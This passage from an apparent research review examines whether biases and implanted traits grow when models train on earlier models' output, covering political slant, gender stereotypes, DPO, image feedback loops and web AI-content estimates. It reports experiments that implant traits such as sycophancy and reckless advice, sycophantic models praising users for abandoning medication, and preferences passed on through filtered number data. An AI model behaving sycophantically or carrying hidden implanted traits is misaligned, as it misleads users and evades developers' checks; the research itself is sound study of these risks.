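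To study disparate bias, they trained two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on the models' own solutions to problems. The "groups" were easy problems from Chinese school exams and hard ones from international olympiads. The gap in accuracy between the groups shrank over the rounds because the models became worse at mathematics overall. Accuracy can fall further on problems that a model usually solves than on those it rarely solves. For example, if accuracy fell from 80% to 60% on easy problems and from 20% to 12% on hard ones, the gap would shrink from 60 points to 48.

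Slant scores have no such floor because the classifier must label every continuation as left or right, so a damaged model can still score as strongly slanted. A stereotype score based on how often a model writes "she" would behave more like slant, while one based on the equal-opportunity gap would behave more like the gap in mathematics.

### How the human text affects the drift

Both studies of news articles found a shift to the right. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found that slant could grow, shrink or change sides, depending on the human text each chain started with. They ran chains of 20 generations that combined restarts with accumulation. In each generation, they picked one of four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned a fresh copy and added its posts to a growing pool, along with new human posts in most versions. The next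 model trained on a sample from that pool.

The test of slant used tweets by US senators from 2021 to build five starting sets, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tweets leaned left. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral. Strong slants in either direction weakened over the generations. A moderate left-wing slant grew, and a moderate right-wing slant turned into a left-wing one.

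A single process could produce these three outcomes. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, every chain moves halfway towards a score of 40, slightly left of neutral.

| Starting score | Final score | Change in slant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | Left-wing slant shrinks |
| 45 | 42.5 | Left-wing slant grows |
| 55 | 47.5 | Right-wing slant becomes left-wing |
| 80 | 60 | Right-wing slant shrinks |

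The direction of change depends on the starting point, as in the experiment by Kattamuri and colleagues. The pattern is also consistent with the attractors that Perez and colleagues found and with the movement towards a prior that the theory predicts.

Extreme tweets on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common, which the average does not show. The shares of moderate tweets stayed roughly the same, and the tweets remained political. When Kovač and colleagues excluded neutral tweets, the point at which slant stayed stable moved further to the left. They suggest that a tendency towards neutral content and a tendency towards the left act together. Chains that used only one of the four base models gave similar results, with a somewhat stronger leftward pull for Falcon3-1B and a weaker one for Llama-3.2-1B.

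The exact position of the stable point depends on the judge, Llama-3.3-70B. If it rates mildly left-wing tweets as neutral or neutral ones as left-wing, the boundary between growth and reversal shifts. The contrast with GPT-2, which drifted to the right, is also hard to interpret because the two experiments differ in models, source texts, training method and measure.

#### Which texts drift most

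Kovač and colleagues also asked which properties of human text affect the loss of quality and variety. They divided tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each, with synthetic text making up an eighth or a quarter of the new material. Losses were greater when the human texts had more varied wording and smaller when the texts were of higher quality. Greater variety of meaning also tended to reduce the loss of quality. These findings are correlations, but the researchers also varied quality directly and found that better text slowed the loss of quality for tweets but made no clear difference for Reddit posts.

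In a further test, the models trained on all three kinds of text together and wrote each kind on request. Of 21 significant links between a property of the human text and a later loss, only three connected a property of one kind of text to a loss in another. If stereotypes behave the same way, biased forum posts would mainly affect the forum posts that later models write. Nobody tested this for slant or stereotypes, and a model asked for a biography may draw on many kinds of text.

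Unexpectedly, the Wikipedia chains lost the most variety when synthetic and human text were both common, and less when nearly all the new text was synthetic. Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from text that resembles what they already tend to write. A model given both kinds would then largely ignore the human text and learn from a smaller pool of synthetic text. The researchers reproduced the pattern in a toy simulation in which learners favoured even numbers and the human data contained only odd ones. The simulation shows that this explanation is possible but does not confirm it. If it is correct, stereotyped text written by models could influence later models more than its share of the data suggests.

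### Does the growth speed up?

Wang and colleagues report a slant score for every round, which allows a simple test for acceleration. If growth speeds up, each rise should be larger than the one before. The table shows the change in the score in each round, in percentage points. For Llama 2, the percentages are the left-leaning share of the first training set.

| Model and version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
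|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, continued training | +7.4 | +4.9 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, restarts | +6.3 | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, 40%, reused prompts | +7.0 | +1.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, 40%, constant mix | +7.1 | +7.1 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, 40%, departing users | +6.5 | +3.9 | +5.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, 20%, reused prompts | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, 20%, constant mix | +3.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
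| Llama 2 7B, 20%, departing users | +3.5 | −2.1 | +3.8 |

None of these series rises faster with each round, and neither do the four in which Qwen trained partly on text by Llama. The first round brought the largest rise in ten of the twelve. In the other two, the rise in a later round exceeded the first by less than 0.3 points.

The first round differs from the later ones because it replaces human text with synthetic text. A large jump followed by smaller changes could reflect that switch more than a slowdown in amplification. With the first round excluded, the third rise was larger than the second in six of the twelve series and smaller in the other six. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this split looks like noise around steady or slowing growth.

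In the main series for Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose by 0.074, then 0.049, then 0.032. Each later rise was about a third smaller than the one before, as would happen if the score were approaching a fixed level. If that continued, the score would settle near 0.78. The upper limit of 1 does not explain the slowdown, since the rises also shrink in log-odds, which have no upper limit. But three rises are too few to establish a plateau, and the mix of prompts was changing at the same time.

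One set of figures shows no slowdown. Wang and colleagues also measured slant in the synthetic training sets for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With departing users, the score rose almost linearly, from 0.02 to 0.22, 0.42 and 0.60, and did not accelerate. These scores are not comparable with the others, because 60% of the human examples leaned right and the starting value of 0.02 therefore cannot be a simple share of right-leaning texts.

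Over the ten rounds of the GPT-2 experiment, the share of right-leaning text peaked and then levelled off. By then much of the text was incoherent, so the plateau may partly be an effect of the classifier. Among the chains that ran for 20 generations, those that began with a strong slant moved gradually towards neutral content.

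## Experiments that implant a trait and follow it

The gender and slant studies followed tendencies that models already had or picked up from ordinary text. Zephaniah Roe and colleagues at the University of Chicago instead gave models a new trait and checked whether it grew as later models trained on earlier models' output. Their paper, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, covers seven traits and models with up to 70 billion parameters. It is the strongest evidence so far against a general tendency for traits to grow.

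The traits were sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), a habit of giving reckless advice ("misalignment") and pessimism about Nvidia's share price. To implant a trait, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3 or Llama 3 model on a small set of model-written examples. For chat models, a couple of dozen could be enough. The resulting seed model wrote new examples, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They repeated this process with each new model. In the terms used earlier, this is replacement with restarts, and no human text was added.

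In one version of this loop, chat models answered questions about personal dilemmas. In the other, which imitates model-written text on the web, models wrote documents from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition."

In each cycle, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers to 12 prompts from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait. A run counted as amplification if

(highest score in cycle 4 or later) − (seed model's score) ≥ 15

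The researchers chose 15 points so that random variation in the scores would rarely count as growth.

### Imitation rarely strengthened a trait

In most runs, the trait held steady or faded. Only 12 of the 270 document runs showed amplification: five for bliss, five for Nvidia pessimism and two for misalignment. The Nvidia runs measured general caution because the researchers thought the narrower opinion was unlikely to survive many cycles.

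Growth also depended on small details. In one chat experiment, the lucky trait grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to zero by the sixth cycle. More text per cycle made traits last longer but didn't make them grow. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, consistent with the theory of iterated learning.

Roe and colleagues then repeated chat runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seeds, which control the randomness in sampling and training. In the main examples, the trait grew again in none of ten repeats for the "lucky" trait and in five of ten for sycophancy. Across all repeats that kept the original seed model, 43 of 170 showed amplification. Of those 43, 36 were for hopelessness, so this trait grew fairly reliably once a model had it.

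When the researchers also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 runs showed amplification. That figure overstates how fragile amplification is, because many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, two extra examples could raise a seed model's score from just above 5 to above 40, so a slightly different training run could fail to implant the trait.

When a trait grew stronger, the text usually became incoherent. The lucky model ended up writing strings of clover and sparkle emojis, which the judge scored as almost maximally lucky, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Strongly sycophantic models were an exception. They remained fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, so a developer could overlook their sycophancy more easily than a model that writes only emojis.

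### Would a stereotype behave the same way?

The original model has little hopelessness, so each restart from it pulls the implanted trait back towards a low level. A stereotype learned in pretraining is already present at every restart, so the equivalent result would be that it stays near the model's usual level rather than fading.

The threshold could also miss slow growth, since a trait that gained two points per cycle for six cycles would not count. Most of the growth in the gender and slant experiments would also fall below the threshold, although their scales are not directly comparable. The equal-opportunity gap that Proskurina and colleagues measured rose by about 7 points at most, and GPT-2's share of right-leaning articles rose by about 14 points after its training on human articles. The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

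The researchers chose the number of seed examples so that starting scores would pass 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80, but a run that starts above 85 has no room to rise by the 15 points the rule requires. One high score after the third cycle is also enough for a run to count, so some of the 12 document runs may reflect noise.

The datasets were also far smaller than those used for pretraining, and 12 prompts per trait give only a rough measurement. Still, the study covered more traits, larger models and many more runs than the experiments that found growth. The researchers explain in their summary that they used extreme examples and no human text because they had seen no amplification in more realistic set-ups. If traits rarely grow under these conditions, a large rise from ordinary imitation seems unlikely, though a rise of a few points remains possible.

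No independent replication appears to have been published. The closest follow-up is *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* by Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had each copy continue sequences of numbers. After removing every output that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers and repeated this for ten generations. Earlier research had shown that a preference can pass from one model to the next through such data, an effect called subliminal learning.

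The owl preference weakened but did not disappear. On prompts that asked for a choice of animal, the first models mentioned owls every time, the next generation 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Two of the three chains may be unusually favourable, because the researchers selected them for how much of their output passed the filter. The decline slowed, so ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would eventually disappear.

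The result depended on how Vo and colleagues tested the models. When they removed the default system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the models' internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the preference. A stereotype test that uses only one kind of prompt could miss an association that appears elsewhere.

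### How preference training can make a trait grow

Roe and colleagues found reliable growth in one setting: direct preference optimisation (DPO) with continued training. Developers use DPO after pretraining to make a model's answers more like those that people or other models prefer. It works in three steps:

1. For each prompt, collect two answers and label one "chosen" and the other "rejected".
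2. Keep a frozen copy of the model as a reference.
3. Adjust the model's weights so that, compared with the reference, the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected))])

P is the probability under the model being trained, P_ref is the probability under the reference model, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β more strongly limits how far the model moves from the reference.

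Imitation and DPO have different targets. A model that imitates text does best when it matches that text. DPO rewards a model for what distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, put this more precisely. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the score that best explains the labels is

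log(P_chosen model(answer) / P_rejected model(answer))

A model can therefore learn to favour a trait that is only slightly more common in the chosen answers.

In the experiment by Roe's team, the newest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. Nobody compared the answers for quality. This represents users who always prefer the latest model, so every round rewards whatever distinguishes that model from the original.

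A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose answers are either lucky or not, and L is the log-odds of a lucky answer. Let k be the strength of one round of training, which depends on β, the learning rate and the number of pairs. Then

continued training: new L = previous L + k × (previous L − original L)

restart: new L = original L + k × (previous L − original L)

Continued training multiplies the distance from the original model by 1 + k each round, so the distance always grows. Restarts multiply it by k, so it shrinks whenever k is below 1. The table uses invented figures for a model that originally gives lucky answers 10% of the time, with k = 0.5.

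| Version | Seed model | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 12.0% | 13.1% | 15.0% | 18.2% | 23.9% | 34.5% |
| Restarts | 12.0% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 10.2% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The predicted rise under continued training speeds up until the share nears its upper limit, and the actual results had a broadly similar shape. Scores for the lucky and bliss traits started near the original model's level and then climbed, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The researchers ran these tests only on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 40 to 160 pairs per round after the first.

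With restarts, the traits grew in only one setup, which combined a constant learning rate with a large set of pairs. That combination would increase k. Even then, the scores stopped rising after the second cycle, which the simple calculation does not explain.

Continued training without preferences did not have the same effect. The researchers found no significant growth when Qwen3-4B-Instruct kept imitating its own documents. When they repeated chat runs in which hopelessness had grown, it grew again in 16 of 30 runs with continued training and 20 of 30 with restarts. However, Wang and colleagues found that political slant grew more under continued imitation, so the starting weights may matter for imitation in some settings.

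The growing traits also damaged the text less than they had under imitation. Coherence ratings stayed fairly high in most DPO runs, although sentences became much shorter. The range of likely next words widened as the lucky trait grew, so the model was not simply converging on one stock answer.

### What real preference data favour

Real preference data does not necessarily favour the newest model, so whether a stereotype grows depends on what the chosen answers have in common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence on sycophancy was observational and could not separate the effect of the preference signal from the effect of the training method. Blank and colleagues tested the signal directly by changing which models wrote the answers.

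The researchers measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. In about half of the preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on new pairs from these two models produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels. Training only to imitate the chosen answers produced less than half the rise seen with DPO.

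The preference data contained no clear examples of a model giving in to a user. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those pairs both the chosen and rejected answers complied. Preference data could in principle strengthen a stereotype in the same way, without containing any obviously stereotyped text. The study did not test stereotypes and covered only one round of DPO.

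Existing measurements suggest that one round changes gender associations only modestly. In the OLMo 3 models that Gadhia and colleagues studied, DPO added much less to the shift towards female characters than the earlier training on example answers did. For OLMo 2 1B, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the gender score on CrowS-Pairs rose from 64.7% to 65.9% during DPO, and the overall score from 59.1% to 59.9%. These changes would matter more if later rounds added to them.

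The same preference data can also affect different models differently. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) had older Llama and Pythia models continue sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and". They measured the gap between how often the continuations portrayed transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people negatively and how often they portrayed women and men negatively. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) followed by DPO, the gap was wider than in the base model for three of four models. In Llama 13B, supervised fine-tuning widened it from 3.9 to 12.3 points, and DPO then widened it to 13.1. DPO applied directly to the base models narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and widened it in Llama 13B.

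Some developers use a reward model to score answers during training in place of human judges. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave such models pairs of continuations, one matching a stereotype and one contradicting it. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 significantly preferred occupational stereotypes, while none significantly preferred the opposite. For race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven preferred the contradicting continuation.

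Results were less consistent on a different test of gender bias, which changed only the pronoun in a sentence about a worker. Six of the 16 models favoured male versions, four favoured female ones and six showed no clear preference. ArmoRM-8B was almost neutral on this test, yet it chose the stereotyped continuation in about 67% of the gender pairs on the other test. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train language models with these reward models, so the effect on a language model's output is unknown.

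Even a moderate preference could have a large effect if developers applied it in every generation. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) analysed a loop in which a developer selects some of a model's outputs and trains the next model on them, and the public then chooses which of the new outputs to keep and share. They proved that when the developer and the public have some favourite outputs in common, all other outputs disappear at an exponential rate.

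A simpler version with one selector shows how quickly a stereotype could spread. Suppose half of a model's texts contain the stereotype, and a selector keeps one text from each random pair. When only one text in the pair contains the stereotype, the selector keeps that text 67% of the time. If each new model reproduces the selected texts exactly, the stereotyped share rises from 50% to about 58%, 67%, 74% and 81% over four rounds. The change is passed on through the selected texts, so restarting each model from the same weights would not necessarily prevent it. The theory assumes that preferences never change, that each model reproduces the selected data perfectly, and that the original human text eventually makes up a negligible share of the data.

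## Evidence from images, classifiers and medical data

Most experiments on language models have run for ten rounds or fewer, and their measures of stereotypes often disagree. Image studies can ease both problems. Small image models take little compute to retrain, so researchers have run loops of 40 and 90 rounds. They can also often count directly how many pictures show women, though the counts become less reliable once the pictures deteriorate.

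### When models label new pictures

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies a loop in which models are trained on photographs that earlier models labeled. Some people tag the photographs they post online by hand, and others let a model do it. A developer later collects the tagged photographs and trains the next model on them. If the first model tags female doctors as nurses, those errors enter the next model's training data.

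This loop combines accumulation with restarts. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k with model labels. The photographs always come from the same human source, so only the labels can drift.

Whether a model amplifies an imbalance depends on how it handles uncertainty. Suppose that two thirds of the healthcare workers in a dataset are nurses, the rest are doctors, and the photographs give no clue to who is which. A classifier that maximises accuracy labels everyone a nurse. If its labels make up half of the next dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses makes more mistakes but leaves the share unchanged.

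Taori and Hashimoto call a learning algorithm uniformly faithful if the bias in its outputs stays within a small distance δ of the bias in its training labels, whatever those labels are. They proved that the total amplification in the loop then never exceeds

δ × (m + k) / m

To see where this comes from, suppose the model always adds exactly δ. Let b be the excess bias of the training data over human data. The human labels in each new batch have no excess bias, and the model's labels have an excess of b + δ. The training data stop changing when

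b = (b + δ) × k / (m + k), which gives b = δ × k / m

The model adds another δ, which gives the bound. If a model exaggerates by 5 points, the limit is 25 points when models label 80% of new examples, 10 points when they label half and about 5.6 points when they label a tenth. Without any new human labels, there is no limit. The proof also assumes that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

Sampling from a model's probabilities is one way to keep δ small. Taori and Hashimoto also expected some classifiers that always pick the most likely label to be faithful. They based this on an earlier conjecture that networks which fit their training labels exactly will reproduce the proportions of those labels among pictures the networks cannot distinguish.

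Their first experiment supports this and shows that a bias can stay almost unchanged over many rounds of retraining. They used small pictures in ten categories, with dogs in half of the pictures, and retrained a classifier for 90 rounds. The share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when they labelled half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset grew tenfold.

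#### Gender and everyday activities

The result was different for imSitu, a dataset of pictures of people doing things such as cooking or jumping. The model had to name the activity and the participants, including their gender. Taori and Hashimoto selected the activities that the dataset associates with women, where women made up 70% of the people pictured. The first model, trained only on human labels, labelled 90% of the people as female. After 16 rounds, that share rose to 97% when models labelled 80% of the new pictures and to 95% when they labelled half.

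For activities associated with men, the models' labels shifted the other way. Women made up 31% of the people in those pictures, but after 16 rounds the models labelled fewer than 10% as female. Gender stereotypes therefore became stronger in both directions, as expected from sharpening. A general shift towards one gender would not produce both changes.

About half of the amplification came before any feedback. In the human labels, women outnumbered men by 2.3 to 1 in the female-associated activities. The first model's labels raised the ratio to 9 to 1, multiplying it by almost four. The 16 rounds of feedback then raised it to about 32 to 1 or 19 to 1, multiplying it by another two to four. The bound doesn't limit the result here, because adding twice the initial error of 20 points to women's original 70% share gives more than 100%.

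#### Labels without any human correction

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, removed the human labels from the loop. They use the term model-induced distribution shift for any change in data that earlier models cause, whether through their labels, their generated content or the loss of users they serve badly. They worked with four datasets:

- **Handwritten digits and house numbers.** The researchers coloured each digit red or green, so that colour stood in for a social group. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, and one answer counted as the favourable label. Green digits had the favourable label more often than red ones.
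- **CelebA.** This dataset contains celebrity faces. The task was to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, and gender was the group.
- **FairFace.** This dataset has a balance of genders and races. The task was to predict gender, and the groups were race and age.

In one set-up, a fixed image generator supplied the pictures, and each classifier learned from the labels assigned by the previous one. Over 40 generations, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15 points. For house numbers, the gap between colours in the rate of favourable labels grew by about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. For FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, and the largest gap in error rates between groups also grew by 0.2.

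These changes are easy to miss from one generation to the next. When Wyllie and colleagues compared each handwritten-digit classifier with its predecessor's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and the gap in error rates averaged less than 0.06, but the gap had grown to more than 0.2 when measured against the original labels. A developer who compares each new language model only with the previous one could miss a slowly growing stereotype in the same way.

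### When models generate the pictures

Wyllie and colleagues also ran chains in which each image generator trained only on pictures made by the previous one. The generators were variational autoencoders, a fairly simple type of image model. The pictures became useless for training classifiers by generation 15 for handwritten digits, by generation 5 for house numbers, and between generations 1 and 5 for faces.

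For CelebA, Wyllie and colleagues report the "complete erasure of the minoritized group", which was men, who made up 42% of the original faces. They used "majoritized" for whichever gender the generators converged on. The generated faces also came to count as unattractive, although slightly more than half of the original faces were labeled "attractive". The result shows that a large group can vanish from generated data, but not that the vanishing group is the one society disadvantages.

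Which class comes to dominate seems to depend on what a typical picture looks like once detail disappears. The handwritten digits converged on a shape like an 8, or like all the digits superimposed, and the house numbers on a shape like a 3. The class that shape belonged to then dominated. In five repeats with handwritten digits, changing the starting share of one colour from 50% to 90% barely changed the outcome. The generators behaved as if they had an attractor, as language models did in the chains of Perez and colleagues.

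The paper also reports harm in datasets that were "initially unbiased", but this claim needs qualification. The standard set of handwritten digits had equal numbers of each colour and each class, yet 70% of the digits with the favourable label were green. FairFace was balanced by race, and the pictures used to train its classifiers came to show mainly older white men. However, the model that identified race was right only 62% of the time and was far more accurate for white faces than for others, so some of the apparent shift could come from its errors.

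In this study, the association that strengthened most clearly was between the colour of the digits and their label. When both the pictures and the labels came from earlier models, this association grew from 70% to almost total, and the classifiers eventually gave the favourable label only to green digits. Colour may have been the only clue left as the shapes blurred.

In a comparison, a fixed labelling model trained on the original data labelled the pictures in every generation. The classifiers trained on these labels ended up 10 to 20 points less accurate, but with much smaller gaps between the colours. The gaps shrank because the classifiers gave nearly every picture in both groups the favourable label. The equal-opportunity gap fell similarly in Proskurina and colleagues' most damaged language model.

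#### Men and women in synthetic chest X-rays

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, on 5,534 chest X-rays from an American hospital. The model received no information about the patient or the diagnosis. Each later generation trained only on 5,534 images from the previous one. The male share rose from 53.2% in the real X-rays to 69.5% by the fourth generation. Patients' apparent ages also became less varied and clustered around 60.

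Random loss of a minority group cannot explain this. With over 5,000 images per round, random sampling would typically move the male share by only one or two percentage points over the whole experiment. In two further runs with smaller datasets, one fixed at 500 images and one that grew to 2,500, the male share reached 74.2% in both. Sampling drift should have been weaker in the larger dataset and could have gone in either direction. When real X-rays made up half of each training set, the male share ended at 52.6%, which suggests that the shift came from the synthetic images. He and colleagues report no control in which a model was trained repeatedly on real X-rays alone.

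The measurement is a bigger concern. He and colleagues name the classifier they used to detect diseases, but not how they determined the sex of the patient in each generated image. Image quality also fell sharply, with the distance from real X-rays on a standard measure growing from 22.9 to 115.9. If the method recognised women partly by the outline of breast tissue, a loss of detail could make some images of women count as male. Having radiologists check the images would show how much of the rise is real.

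### Why some gaps shrank

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) found no consistent amplification. They used much larger datasets but tested only one generation. They took about 2.8 million captioned pictures from the web and used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to make a new picture from each caption. They then replaced between 0% and 100% of the originals with the generated pictures, in steps of 20%, and trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on each mixture.

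Half of the comparisons showed no clear trend. As the synthetic share grew, the gap in the model's accuracy at finding the right picture for a caption widened between age groups, narrowed between women and men, and stayed the same between lighter and darker skin tones.

Another test comes closer to measuring stereotypes. Chen and colleagues trained two captioning models on COCO, a smaller dataset. They removed words such as "woman" from the captions and had a classifier guess the person's gender or skin tone from what remained. If the classifier can do this, the remaining words are associated with the group. The table shows how much easier the group was to guess from the models' captions than from human ones, so a higher score means more amplification.

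| Group and captioning model | 0% synthetic | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ClipCap | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Gender, Transformer | 3.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Skin tone, ClipCap | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Skin tone, Transformer | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The Transformer's score for gender doubled when 20% of the pictures were synthetic but ended below its starting value when all of them were. The skin-tone association grew in ClipCap but not in the Transformer.

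Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. First, the original datasets were already unbalanced (annotators counted 7,466 men and 3,314 women in COCO's validation pictures), so replacing the original pictures changes little if Stable Diffusion has a similar imbalance. Second, Stable Diffusion tended to blur faces in pictures of several people, which hides gender and age. The researchers found examples of blurring but did not test either explanation directly. A reduction in bias that depends on blurred faces would probably disappear with better image generators.

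The human-written captions probably also limited the change, because a caption that mentions a woman prompts the generator to draw one. Similarly, the human-written openings in Proskurina and colleagues' experiment often determined the gender of the person described.

### Under-representation and stereotypes

A set of X-rays that is 70% male under-represents women, but it does not associate men with any particular trait. Under-representation and stereotyped association can occur separately. Suppose that women make up 88% of nurses and 18% of surgeons in a body of text, and that training on model outputs halves the odds of a worker being female in every occupation. The shares fall to 79% and 10%, but the odds of being female are still 33 times as high for a nurse as for a surgeon, so the association between gender and occupation is as strong as before.

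To find a stereotype in the X-rays, researchers would need to compare women and men with the same disease. For instance, if most real patients with a disease were men, a stronger link between that disease and men in the synthetic images than in the real ones would count as a stereotype. He et al. report results for disease and sex separately.

| Study and data | Human data in later rounds | Rounds | What the researchers measured | Result |
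|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and Hashimoto, activities | Yes | 16 | Association of gender with activities | Grew in both directions |
| Wyllie and colleagues, coloured digits | No | 40 | Association of colour with a label | Became almost total |
| Wyllie and colleagues, CelebA | No | 5–10 | Share of men | Fell from 42% to 0% |
| He and colleagues, X-rays | No | 4 | Share of men | Rose from 53% to 70% |
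| Chen and colleagues, web pictures | Captions, and up to 100% of pictures | 1 | Gaps in accuracy between groups | Mixed |

Only the experiment on activities shows a social stereotype growing over several rounds. It also included human labels in every round, so it is more realistic than the chains trained only on model output.

### From pictures to text

Taori and Hashimoto also tested their theory on text. They retrained GPT-2 for about a dozen rounds on sentence completions, and models wrote 80% of the new completions. When they sampled from the likely words, 14.5% of completions were toxic at both the start and the end. When they used beam search, the toxic share fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, further below the 23% in the human text. The average number of quotation marks, a simple sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

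The researchers then overtrained the model to make it fit its training text more exactly. With beam search, the number of quotation marks ended at 0.8 instead of 5.7, as the theory of faithful models would predict. But its output was less coherent, and the model copied more of it from the training data.

A stereotype should therefore drift less when developers sample training text than when they always take the most likely wording. Sampling may not be enough for chatbots, because post-training can move their output away from the text they learned from. The chatbots Menz and colleagues tested used "she" for at least 98% of nurses, against 88% in the census. If the chatbots' training text resembled the census, δ would be 10 points or more. With δ at 10 points and models writing a tenth of new biographies, the bound would be about 11 points. About one point of that would come from the loop,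 and the rest from the model's own exaggeration.

This estimate assumes that retraining never makes the model exaggerate more. Text can also drift in more ways than the labels in Taori and Hashimoto's loop, since a language model's output can vary in whom it describes as well as how it describes them.

The X-ray study also included language models, though He and colleagues did not track patients' sex in the generated text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 216,307 radiology reports, then restarted from the original GPT-2 in each round and trained only on the previous model's reports. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports. Restarting from a pretrained model evidently does not protect rare content when the training data no longer includes human text. The researchers generated the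 reports at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded unlikely words, which would have sped up the loss.

Another of their experiments shows how word counts can mislead when text deteriorates. By the fourth generation, a model that wrote reports from real X-rays classed 95.2% of the images as normal, but according to another count it also reported a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in 95.2% of them. Both figures could be correct if most reports contained a stock phrase such as "no pneumothorax" and the second count ignored the "no". A count of gendered words near occupations could go wrong similarly if a model began to repeat one sentence about nurses.

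## What is observed on the web and in released models

In most retraining experiments, one model learns from its own output, and researchers control how much human text it receives. In practice, models from many developers add text to a web that also contains a great deal of human writing, and each developer selects training data from this mixture. How closely the experiments resemble this process depends largely on how much model-written text is online and how much of it reaches training data.

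### How much of the web AI has written

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that by mid-2025 AI had written or helped write about 35% of newly published English-language websites. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive for August 2022 to May 2025, using at most one page per site. They took the longest paragraph from the earliest archived version of each page and, if that paragraph had at least 100 words, ran it through Pangram, a commercial detector. In their own tests, Pangram made no errors on texts of more than 50 words, though they used only 20 AI texts and 20 human ones for each range of lengths. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), from the University of Chicago, also found that Pangram's error rates were near zero on medium and long passages.

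Four other studies sampled Common Crawl, which supplies much of the text used to train language models. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) checked 10,000 English pages from each crawl with an open version of the detector Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran the same open detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages, added a second detector for English, and corrected the results for detector errors. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classified whole sites based on 15 pages from each and counted only those whose text was mostly machine-written. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (Graphite, a marketing firm, 2026) averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 articles.

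| Study | What the researchers counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
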